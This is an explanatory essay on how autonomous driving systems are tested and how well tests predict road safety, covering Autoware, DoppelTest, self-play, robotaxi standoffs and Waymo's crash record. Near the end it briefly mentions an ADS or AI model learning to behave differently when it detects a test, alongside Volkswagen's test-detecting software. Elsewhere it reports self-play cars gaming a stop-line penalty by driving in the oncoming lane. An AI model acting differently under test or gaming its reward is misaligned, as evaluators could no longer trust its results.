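At the University of Michigan, Liu and colleagues tested the two-part assessment mentioned earlier. Their Driver Licensing Test has 14 city-driving scenarios, covering the types of crash that make up 71.5% of all crashes in city driving. For each version of a scenario, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared this with recorded human driving. The hardest cut-ins require harder braking than 99% of the recorded drivers used. The researchers left out versions that needed almost no response and versions that demanded more than any recorded driver managed.

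This gave 723 cases. The vehicle under test attempts each case three times and fails the whole test if it collides once. By comparison, a human candidate can make 15 minor faults and pass.

The researchers tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source ADS used in the track tests described earlier. They ran it in simulation and gave it the true positions of other road users, so its sensors played no part. Autoware passed six scenarios and failed eight:

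| Scenario | Cases without a collision |
|---|---|
| Following another car | 40 of 40 |
| Turning left across traffic | 53 of 53 |
| Pedestrian at a marked crossing | 50 of 50 |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 of 40 |
| Stopped vehicle partly in the way | 84 of 84 |
| Traffic lights | 40 of 40 |
| Car drifts over from the next lane | 39 of 46 |
| Turning right into traffic | 26 of 37 |
| Car cuts in | 32 of 46 |
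| Oncoming car turns left across its path | 36 of 57 |
| Car turns right into its path | 33 of 72 |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 19 of 74 |
| Pedestrian away from a crossing | 7 of 33 |
| Oncoming car drifts into its lane | 0 of 51 |

In seven of the eight failed scenarios, someone moves into Autoware's path when Autoware would normally have priority. Autoware stopped for every pedestrian at a marked crossing but hit most of those who crossed elsewhere, including one in an easy case who started 14.7 metres away. When an oncoming car turned left, Autoware needed to slow at more than 4.3 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. It began braking within a second, but its deceleration never exceeded 3 metres per second squared. The other vehicles held their speed whatever Autoware did, so real drivers might have prevented some of these collisions.

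With only three attempts per case, an unsafe car can pass a case by luck. A car that crashes one time in ten in a particular case has a 73% chance of passing it. The full test of 2,169 runs is much stricter, and a car that crashes once per 1,000 runs has only an 11% chance of passing. But if its developer could take the whole test ten times, the chance of at least one pass would rise to 70%. British learners who fail have to wait at least ten working days and pay again to retake the test. An assessor of ADSs would need to limit attempts in a similar way, or at least count them.

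In the second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps in continuous traffic around a simulated copy of Mcity, which has six signalled junctions and three roundabouts. Each simulated driver has a small chance of failing to notice a vehicle, light or sign for a while. The researchers tuned these lapses to match Michigan's crash records, in which human drivers crash about once every 333,000 miles. They then used NADE to speed up the test.

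About 3,500 simulated laps gave an estimated crash rate for Autoware of one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The comparison isn't exact. Crash records leave out many light bumps, while the simulation counted even impacts below 5 mph, which makes Autoware look worse. The simulation also left out sensor errors, which probably makes Autoware look better. But these differences seem unlikely to account for a factor of 1,000.

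An examiner who rode with Autoware for 40 minutes at an average of 25 mph would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing a crash. A careful examiner might have noticed late braking, but only if someone had stepped into the road.

The laps also exposed faults that would be hard to find with a fixed list of scenarios. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then stopped permanently. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped on a green light for a car that was facing a red one, because its predictions did not account for traffic lights. The crash-rate estimate left out laps on which Autoware got stuck, so a low crash rate alone would not show that a company's car drives well.

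On the real track, the researchers tried two of the scenarios with a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software. In one, a foam car turned across the Tesla's path, and in the other, a dummy child crossed the road. The Tesla used its own sensors and passed all ten cases, while Autoware had failed both scenarios in simulation. But if the ten cases were a random sample, the Tesla's result would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. The researchers intended only to show that their method works on a track.

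The University of Michigan has tested commercial vehicles since at least 2023, when it began assessing a shuttle of the type planned for Detroit, according to its *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023). An opinion article in The Hill gives Mcity's account of a longer licensing test, with roughly 50 tests and hundreds of scenarios, and reports that Mcity has found deficiencies in several commercial systems.

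### A driving licence for machines

Henry Liu, who leads Mcity, wants the US government to require a driving test before an ADS may use public roads. In TTNews' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*, he suggests that it include an unprotected left turn, a stop sign and a small pedestrian crossing the road. Outsiders can currently see little of how American companies test their vehicles, but an independent body could give every company the same official test and publish the results. Liu expects companies ready for large-scale deployment to find such a test easy, and accepts that no test could prevent every crash.

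People also understand driving tests. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar licensing routines may build trust better than technical checklists. That is an advantage only if the trust is justified. Someone who hears that a car has "passed its driving test" will probably assume it can do everything they expect of a human driver, including things examiners don't test because they assume human applicants can do them.

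Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, objects to this in *A Driver Test for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). American states require drivers to pass a test and, typically, to be at least 16. A 12-year-old who drives brilliantly still cannot get a licence, because driving takes maturity as well as skill. Mature drivers notice when something is wrong, avoid dangerous situations, improvise, and allow for other people's mistakes. Koopman accepts that an ADS may avoid drunk or distracted driving, but argues that this doesn't give it good judgement in unexpected situations.

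He also argues that a short acceptance test can show that software is unsafe, if it crashes, but can never show that it is safe. As a substitute for "being 16", he would want evidence of rigorous engineering before the car took a driving test, such as following ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems.

The analogy is loose, since a well-run engineering team can still build a car with poor judgement. But Koopman is right that assessors need evidence from outside the test, and the UN rules of June 2026 require it in the form of a safety case and an audited safety management system. In later work, Koopman and Widen set several requirements that an autonomous vehicle must meet together. These include being safer than human drivers in comparable conditions, avoiding negligent driving, and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. An ADS could be safer than human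 drivers on average and still drive past stopped school buses, which a human examiner would not accept.

It is also hard to define good driving. Sivak and Schoettle ask whether a car should pass a driving test by obeying traffic law or by driving as people do, since joining fast motorway traffic at the speed limit can be dangerous. British examiners mark candidates down for both speeding and undue hesitation, and use their judgement to decide what is acceptable between the two. A test that has to give every company the same result for the same driving would need written limits for both.

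A test is still worth having despite these objections. In June 2026, 48% of British driving tests ended in failure, mostly for things that a dangerous driver does often. A licensing test can likewise screen out an ADS that fails often. An assessor who randomly picked three of the 33 cases with a pedestrian away from a crossing would have had a 99% chance of including one that Autoware failed. But if a car failed only once in 10,000 such encounters, 100 runs would have a 1% chance of revealing the problem.

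A test can also limit where or when a car may drive. Sivak and Schoettle propose a restricted licence for an ADS that cannot yet handle snow or darkness. Its maker could extend the licence to those conditions by updating the car and passing another test. California's restriction on Waymo has much the same effect, but the state imposed it only after cars had driven into work zones. A licensing test with a staged work zone and a police car holding back traffic might have led to the same restriction earlier.

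## When the other vehicles are driven by people or by autonomous systems

The foam car and dummy child in the track tests could not respond to the Tesla, and the drivers in Michigan's simulated laps were only models of people. Testers can also have real people or another ADS drive the background vehicles. The choice affects which faults a test can find and how easily testers can explain a crash.

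| Who drives the background vehicle | Repeatability | Adaptation | Range of behaviour | Danger | Who is at fault in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Low | Full, including learning from one run to the next | Very wide, but rare mistakes seldom appear | Real on a track, none in a simulator | Either driver, often open to dispute |
| A fixed script | Very high | None | Only what the testers wrote | Small with a foam target | Often the script |
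| A learned simulated driver | High if testers fix the random numbers | Reacts, though not always as people would | Mostly ordinary recorded driving | None | Either driver, or an error in the traffic model |
| Another ADS | Fairly high, with small differences in timing | Reacts according to its own rules | Narrow and mostly law-abiding | None in simulation | With a copy, the software under test; with a rival's ADS, open to dispute |

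### People as opponents

In a driving simulator, a person sits at a steering wheel and pedals in front of a screen, and the program puts their car on the same virtual road as the vehicle under test. If the ADS slows down, the person decides how to respond. Testers can give the person a reason to drive aggressively, such as a deadline, and can let the cars crash.

However, participants know that a crash can't hurt them, and someone who has faced five emergency stops in twenty minutes will expect another. A small group is also likely to miss rare behaviour. If one driver in 100 pulls out without looking, a study with 30 participants has only a 26% chance of including one.

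On a track, trained drivers can perform manoeuvres that leave some room for error, but foam targets are safer if the vehicles might touch. A driver who changes lanes 0.2 seconds late at a closing speed of 5 metres per second leaves a gap 1 metre too short, a much larger error than a robot platform makes. Trained drivers will also swerve away if the ADS fails to respond. This prevents the collision, so testers have to judge the ADS by how late it braked.

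People may drive differently around a car they know is autonomous. If they expect it to brake for them, they may cut in more closely than they would in front of a human driver. Simulated drivers trained on recordings of people driving among human-driven cars would then leave larger gaps when cutting in front of a robotaxi than real drivers would. To test this, testers could have the same car drive the same way with and without visible signs that it is autonomous, and measure the gaps other drivers leave.

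### The crossing game

An ADS that always gives way may invite other people to go first. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to study this at pedestrian crossings. He treats the encounter as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield but both want to avoid a collision. With invented times, the outcomes are:

| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
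|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian saves 10 seconds, car loses 10 | Collision |
| Pedestrian waits | Both lose a few seconds | Car saves 10 seconds, pedestrian loses 10 |

A pedestrian should cross if they expect the car to give way and wait if they expect it to keep going. Millard-Ball writes in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that on most streets pedestrians yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or inattentive.

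Suppose a pedestrian would rather wait 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, than be hit. If q is the chance that the car fails to stop, crossing is worthwhile when

10 × (1 − q) > 10,000,000 × q

which requires q to be below about one in a million. If one human driver in 1,000 isn't paying attention, the pedestrian should wait. If an autonomous car fails to stop only once in ten million encounters, the pedestrian should cross every time.

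The cost to the car rises quickly as the street gets busier. If pedestrians arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and the car needs T seconds with nobody crossing, its average wait is

(e^(λT) − 1) / λ − T

If T is 5 seconds, the car waits an average of 1.5 seconds when a pedestrian arrives every 10 seconds, 17 seconds when one arrives every 2 seconds, and more than two minutes when one arrives every second. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball thinks this disadvantage could slow the adoption of autonomous cars in cities, but that the cars could also encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking.

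The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that the prediction depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are autonomous. If they can't, they have to judge the risk by the average car. With the numbers above, more than 99.9% of cars would have to be autonomous before crossing became worthwhile. A robotaxi with sensors on its roof is easy to recognise, so people could start exploiting it much sooner.

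Millard-Ball's prediction comes from a model, and he had not tested it himself when UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* described it. Pedestrians may also behave differently once they are used to the cars. Someone who steps in front of a robotaxi every day can learn that it stops, and expect the same of every car in the fleet that runs the same software.

People may learn to take advantage of a cautious car, which a scripted pedestrian can't do. To test for this, researchers could have the same people meet the car repeatedly and record whether they leave smaller gaps each time. If they do, making the ADS more assertive would shorten its delays but also increase the danger to anyone who still expected it to stop.

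### Copies of the same software

When a car collides with a scripted vehicle, testers have to work out which one was at fault. Huai, Chen and colleagues avoid much of this work in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* by having the same software drive every car. If two of the cars collide, the fault is in that software, whichever car caused the collision.

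The testing tool DoppelTest runs up to five copies of Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source ADS. A coordinating program reads each copy's position, direction and speed and passes them to the others as if their sensors had detected the car. A genetic algorithm varies the cars' routes and starting times, the pedestrians' paths and the timing of the traffic lights, and can add or remove cars and pedestrians. It favours scenarios in which road users come close together, their routes cross, the cars make many different decisions, or the cars break rules.

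After each run, DoppelTest checks for collisions, red-light violations, failures to stop at stop signs, and failures to plan a route. In 240 hours of testing on a map of a street in Sunnyvale, California, it found 165 violations. Huai and colleagues examined each one and discarded 42 collisions in which pedestrians, who followed fixed paths, walked into slow-moving cars that had the right of way. They traced the other 123 to eight types of fault:

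| Fault in Apollo | Violations |
|---|---|
| Reacts too late when another road user changes direction | 41 |
| Rolls past a stop sign at about 0.2 m/s | 33 |
| Fails to plan a new path around something moving slowly into its way | 19 |
| Predicts another road user's path wrongly | 12 |
| Returns unsafely to its lane after using the oncoming lane | 9 |
| Stops on the line at a traffic light, then drives on while it is red | 5 |
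| Goes ahead of a vehicle at a junction when it should give way | 2 |
| Finds no route where one exists | 2 |

The red-light fault occurred because Apollo looks for signals using a line that starts at the front of the car. In one run, a light turned yellow as the car approached, and the car braked but stopped on the stop line. Its front had already passed the stop line, so Apollo no longer took the signal into account and turned left on red. Huai and colleagues suggest that Apollo should allow for the length of the car.

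Another crash involved three copies. A yellow car began to pass a stopped green car by using the oncoming lane, then stopped on the centre line to give way to an approaching red car. The red car treated the yellow one as an obstacle and tried to go round it, but the green car blocked its way and it stopped too. The yellow car then moved back into its own lane and hit the green car, which by then was moving at 10 metres per second. A scripted red car would have followed its planned path whatever the yellow car did, so this sequence of decisions would have been hard to set up with scripted cars.

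For comparison, the researchers spent another 240 hours testing one copy of Apollo among obstacles that moved at constant speed and didn't react to anything around them. This produced 1,109 collisions, and Huai and colleagues blamed the obstacles for all of them. In 1,097 cases, the obstacle hit Apollo from behind. These obstacles are much cruder than the trained adversaries described earlier, so the comparison doesn't show that DoppelTest finds more faults than methods that use such adversaries.

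In the other 12 collisions, the other vehicle broke a traffic rule that Apollo had predicted it would obey. Apollo may not have been legally at fault, but a careful human driver might have seen that the other vehicle wasn't slowing down. DoppelTest looks for crashes that the software caused, so it leaves out some that the software could have prevented.

Copies also share assumptions. Suppose an ADS responds in half a second, never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, and assumes that no other vehicle does either. It follows 15 metres behind another car at 25 metres per second. If a person is driving the car ahead and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the ADS needs a gap of 25.5 metres, so it crashes. If the car ahead is a copy braking as hard as it can, the ADS needs only 12.5 metres and stops in time, so a test with only copies would never reveal this fault, however long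 it ran.

DoppelTest also gives each copy the true positions of the others, so the method can't find faults in detection. Testers could replace some copies with a rival's ADS, which would make different assumptions, but they could then no longer tell automatically whose software was at fault in a crash.

### Learning to drive among copies

In self-play, copies of one neural network drive every car in the simulation, and a training program adjusts the network as they drive so that the cars reach their destinations with fewer collisions. As the network improves, the other cars around each one also drive better. Engineers don't need to write scenarios or collect human driving data.

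The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, a simulator from Apple described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used it to train one network to control cars, lorries, bicycles and pedestrians. It runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The researchers gave each road user different priorities, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights and a few drove against the traffic. Road users could not see each other's priorities, so the network had to learn to cope with unpredictable behaviour.

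Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. That distance is slightly more than New York's taxis drove in the year described earlier. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost under $8,000.

The trained network beat the best specialised systems on three simulated benchmarks, CARLA, Waymax and nuPlan, without training on any of them. In Waymax it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged the network to be at fault in five of these. They attributed 104 to the simulated traffic and 78 to scenarios that began with the car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they did not blame the network for any of them.

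According to the paper's introduction, these tests took place among recorded human drivers, but in nuPlan and Waymax the other cars used versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In Waymax, the cars followed paths that people had driven, while IDM controlled their speed. The results therefore show that the network could handle rule-based drivers it had not encountered in training, which is easier than handling people.

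In a separate GIGAFLOW test, every simulated car was driven by a copy of the same network, with settings that put safety first, and the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The paper compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, but those drivers shared the road with drunk and distracted people. A network that drives well among careful copies of itself may do much worse among other drivers.

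*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that self-play has had most of its successes in zero-sum games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Drivers, however, mostly want to cooperate, and there can be several equally good ways to do it. If one group of cars learns to pass oncoming traffic on the left and another learns to pass on the right, each group can drive without crashing among its own cars, but cars from different groups may crash when they meet.

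*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* measured a milder version of this problem. Cars trained only by self-play had a collision rate of 1.0% when driving among copies of themselves and 2.7% among replayed human traffic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained a second network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised the self-play cars for departing from its choices. The rate of collisions that the cars caused in replayed traffic fell from 2.1% to 0.7%.

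However, the cars also left the road more often, in 1.4% of cases instead of 0.6%, so the share that reached their destination without colliding or leaving the road barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. Replayed drivers also can't react to the cars, so a test with live people would be stronger evidence that the cars had learned human conventions. *SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach, but uses a large traffic model trained on human driving to keep self-play close to human behaviour.

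In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen tried to follow GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a side road had to give way to one on a main road. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way instead. When the researchers hid the lines that mark where to give way, only one of the 63 outcomes changed. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who had priority. This could be dangerous around people who expect priority on a main road.

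The cars also learned to avoid the penalty for crossing a red stop line by driving round it in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues trained a much smaller network than GIGAFLOW's, for far fewer simulated years, so some of these problems might disappear with more training. But the network had no reason to learn which car should go first as long as the other copies cooperated. The researchers expect to need explicit rewards for obeying traffic rules, human driving data, or both.

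They also found that cooperation affected the crash rate during training. Cars whose penalty for colliding was in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of the collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. When one of these cars was involved, the other driver's caution made little difference. A test in which every driver is careful will therefore underestimate how often a careful ADS crashes among reckless drivers.

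Self-play may not always be necessary. In one comparison, *DriveZero* (2026) found that self-play had no consistent advantage over training a single car in mixed simulated traffic, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. Most of the self-play work gives the network the positions of other vehicles directly, but *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to networks that drive from simulated camera images.

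### Standoffs between robotaxis

Self-play cars can also get stuck. When Sisask and colleagues' car tried to overtake with another vehicle coming towards it, both sometimes braked in time and then stayed where they were. Robotaxis have had similar standoffs on public roads. On 4 November, Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported that a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between it and another Waymo. The previous month, Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, described a video of a three-way standoff between a Waymo, a Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox.

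Two cautious autonomous cars can block each other even if neither has a fault. Suppose each waits three seconds, edges forward, and stops again if the other moves. If both start at the same moment, they will repeat this indefinitely. If each car instead has a 50% chance of moving in each round, exactly one will move in about half of the rounds, and the chance that they are still stuck after ten rounds is about one in 1,000. Between human drivers, usually one waves the other through or gets impatient and goes first.

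Press reports of encounters between different companies' robotaxis describe standoffs, not crashes, though minor contact might not make the news. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, two Waymos touched in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, but only because a speeding car hit one and pushed it into the other, so this should not be counted as a failed interaction between two autonomous systems.

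### When a fleet stops together

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that social media videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. The power outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

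Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive each minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. A test with one car at one dark traffic signal would not reveal this problem, because somebody would answer almost immediately. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves. Waymo later updated the whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power failures.

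A larger stoppage hit Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that about 80 to 100 cars stopped on main roads and could not move. It also reported that several vehicles rear-ended stopped cars and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries and gave a system failure as the preliminary cause.

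The same report attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which made the cars stop where they were as a safety measure. Baidu had not confirmed this or published a detailed cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The service returned to some outlying districts in August, four months after the stoppage. Stopping may be reasonable for a single car on a quiet street, but it is much more dangerous when dozens of cars stop on a city's ring roads.

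Crash and breakdown rates for individual cars don't show this risk. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars has a 0.1% chance of stalling on any given day. The cars could stall independently, perhaps because of worn parts, or they could all stall together because of one fault in their shared software:

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stalls per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least ten cars stall on the same day | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
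| Chance that all 1,000 stall on the same day | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 100 days without a stall | Practically zero | 90% |

With independent faults, a day with ten stalls would come about once in 25,000 years, while the shared fault would stop the whole fleet about once every three years. Yet over 100 days, the fleet with the shared fault would probably have no stalls, so it would look safer. Real fleets have both kinds of fault. Even if only a tenth of each car's risk were shared, all 1,000 cars would stop together about once every 27 years.

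Testers can look for shared faults by simulating the whole fleet, including its remote workers and communications. They can turn off every traffic light in a simulated district, or cut every car's connection at once, and measure how many roads the cars block and for how long. Operators can also limit the damage from a faulty software update by installing it on a few cars first, though this doesn't help if a power failure triggers a fault that every version shares.

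In June 2026, China completed the final draft of a mandatory national standard that requires an ADS to respond sensibly by itself if communications become unstable or remote assistance fails, 凤凰网科技 reports. A track crew can check this by disconnecting one car and watching whether it pulls over safely. It would take a simulation of the fleet to check whether 100 disconnected cars could all find somewhere to pull over at rush hour.

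## Whether test results predict safety on the road

Researchers can check a test by comparing its results with what later happens on the road. They have done this longest for crash-test ratings, because ratings vary between models, many thousands of cars of each model are in use, and police record serious crashes.

Tingvall (2002) compared Euro NCAP's stars with injuries in real collisions between cars. For severe and fatal injuries, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no score. Minor injuries did not differ significantly, and the link between stars and safety may be weaker for individual models. Later Swedish data cover 202,360 two-car crashes reported by police and 57,863 injuries reported by emergency care centres. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of death was 40% lower, plus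 or minus 16 percentage points.

*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) found a clear trend in the United States towards fewer driver deaths in vehicles that did well in IIHS's first frontal test. The trend varied across vehicle groups and was not always statistically significant. The fairest comparison used head-on crashes between two vehicles of the same type, one rated good and one poor, so both drivers were in the same collision. The driver of the vehicle rated good had 74% lower odds of dying. Across all crashes the difference was 34%, but the confidence interval included no effect.

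*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) examined a harder test, in which only a quarter of the vehicle's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. The study measured driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash between 2012 and 2020, adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in such a crash than drivers of poor-rated ones.

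That 12% probably understates how well the test works. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), federal data don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to include every frontal crash. When IIHS introduced the test, small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of vehicles with good ratings in the older test. If a good rating helped only in that quarter, a 12% reduction across all frontal crashes would mean a reduction of nearly half in small-overlap crashes.

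### How many lives the ratings saved

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that better results in IIHS's tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They first calculate a test's effectiveness, E, which is the percentage by which the death rate per registered vehicle is lower for good-rated vehicles than for the rest. If D people died in a given year, and the share of good-rated vehicles has risen from G₀ to G since the test began, the number of lives saved that year is

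D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

For people wearing seat belts in side crashes, E is 0.47. If 1,000 of them died in a year when the share of good-rated vehicles had risen from 20% to 90%, the formula gives 570 lives saved.

The estimate is only as accurate as E, and vehicles with good ratings differ from the others in more than their structure. For example, their occupants wear seat belts more often. Schumacher and colleagues allowed for this by calculating belted and unbelted deaths separately, which lowered the estimate from 52,937 to 48,352. They also compared only vehicles with certain safety features, such as frontal airbags, but did not adjust for the driver's age or sex or the vehicle's weight. How people drive also affects death rates. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* suggests that driver behaviour is the most likely reason why more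 people die in sports cars than in ordinary cars.

IIHS was also estimating the value of its own programme. But earlier studies that did adjust for drivers and weight found effects of similar size for most of the tests. The ratings therefore very probably predict deaths, even if the total of 48,352 is uncertain.

### Designing to a test and recognising one

At first, IIHS ran the small-overlap test only on the driver's side. In 2016 it took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that one performed at a good level, three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The crash pushed the structure of the poor performer, a 2015 Toyota RAV4, as much as 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver-side test had, and the door opened. Toyota had reinforced the driver's side in later model years but not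 the passenger's side, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front*.

Some difference between the sides is natural, because the structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to strengthen the driver's side first, since every car has a driver. But when it repeated the older, moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, both did well. Manufacturers sell many models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the moderate-overlap test on the other side of the car. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to make both sides equally strong for it.

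IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and nearly every vehicle it tests now earns a good rating on both sides. Schumacher and colleagues found that the death rate for belted occupants was only 3% lower in vehicles with a good passenger-side rating. However, they counted drivers as well as front passengers. A stronger passenger side does little for drivers, so the benefit to passengers may be larger.

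Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised when they were being tested. Regulators measured exhaust gases while the car ran on rollers and followed a published speed profile. The main American city profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles, so every car under test has travelled nearly the same distance at any given second. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues found that the engine software used conditions such as time and distance to detect a test, and turned down some of the emission controls when it didn't detect one. They found a potential cheating function in 406 of the 926 software versions they examined. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

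The RAV4's driver side was as strong in a real crash as in the laboratory, so its rating was accurate for drivers. The mistake was to assume that the rating also applied to passengers. Volkswagen's results were not accurate for any normal journey. If a car is designed to the test, testers can change the test, as IIHS did when it tested the passenger side. A new speed profile helps against software that detects tests only if the software fails to detect the new profile too. Regulators also need to measure cars on ordinary roads or inspect the code.

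An ADS could pass a track test without driving as safely on the road. Its developers might tune it to the published cut-in distances, or it might drive more cautiously whenever it detected a foam car. A neural network could learn this caution from training on test tracks, even if its developers didn't intend it. AI models that recognise when they are being tested raise the same problem.

### Waymo's road record

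Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

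Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rates from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Crash rates vary within a city, so they gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate of injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. The other two rows are not corrected for underreporting.

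The comparison uses the average driver and does not adjust for the time of day. In the earlier example, sober, alert drivers had 56% of the average crash rate. Waymo would have about 68% fewer injury crashes than those drivers. Waymo says it can't use real data to compare its cars with attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles those drivers drive.

Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. This probably explains little of the difference, because airbags deploy in an empty car too, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

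*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), an independent analysis, also found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. It used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers removed duplicates, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The 68% figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes, so chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 59% to 75%. It also varies by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

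The evidence is not fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Still, two groups using different methods found just over 80% fewer injury crashes, and the error in the benchmark for human drivers would have to be very large to account for that difference.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The national rate is only a rough benchmark for city streets. Waymo's distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if a single version of the software drives the whole distance without a death, and Waymo's figures combine many versions.

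The best available evidence is the combined count of crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo had about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. A car that prevented so many serious injuries very likely prevented deaths too, but the size of that effect is unknown.

### Failures that earlier testing did not prevent

Crash rates don't include cases where a car breaks an important rule without crashing. When a car does this on the road, its developers may never have tested the scenario, may have tested an unrealistic version of it, or may have scored the result wrongly. They may also have known about the fault and failed to fix it.

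American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped but then drove on while children could still have been crossing. The cause was a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses. With the new predictions, it sometimes identified a stopped car as being in the bus's way and made it move.

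Waymo knows of 12 police citations and no collisions resulting from this fault between 25 September and 14 November. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Ordinary test driving could easily miss such a fault, but repeated tests with a staged bus might have found it in a day.

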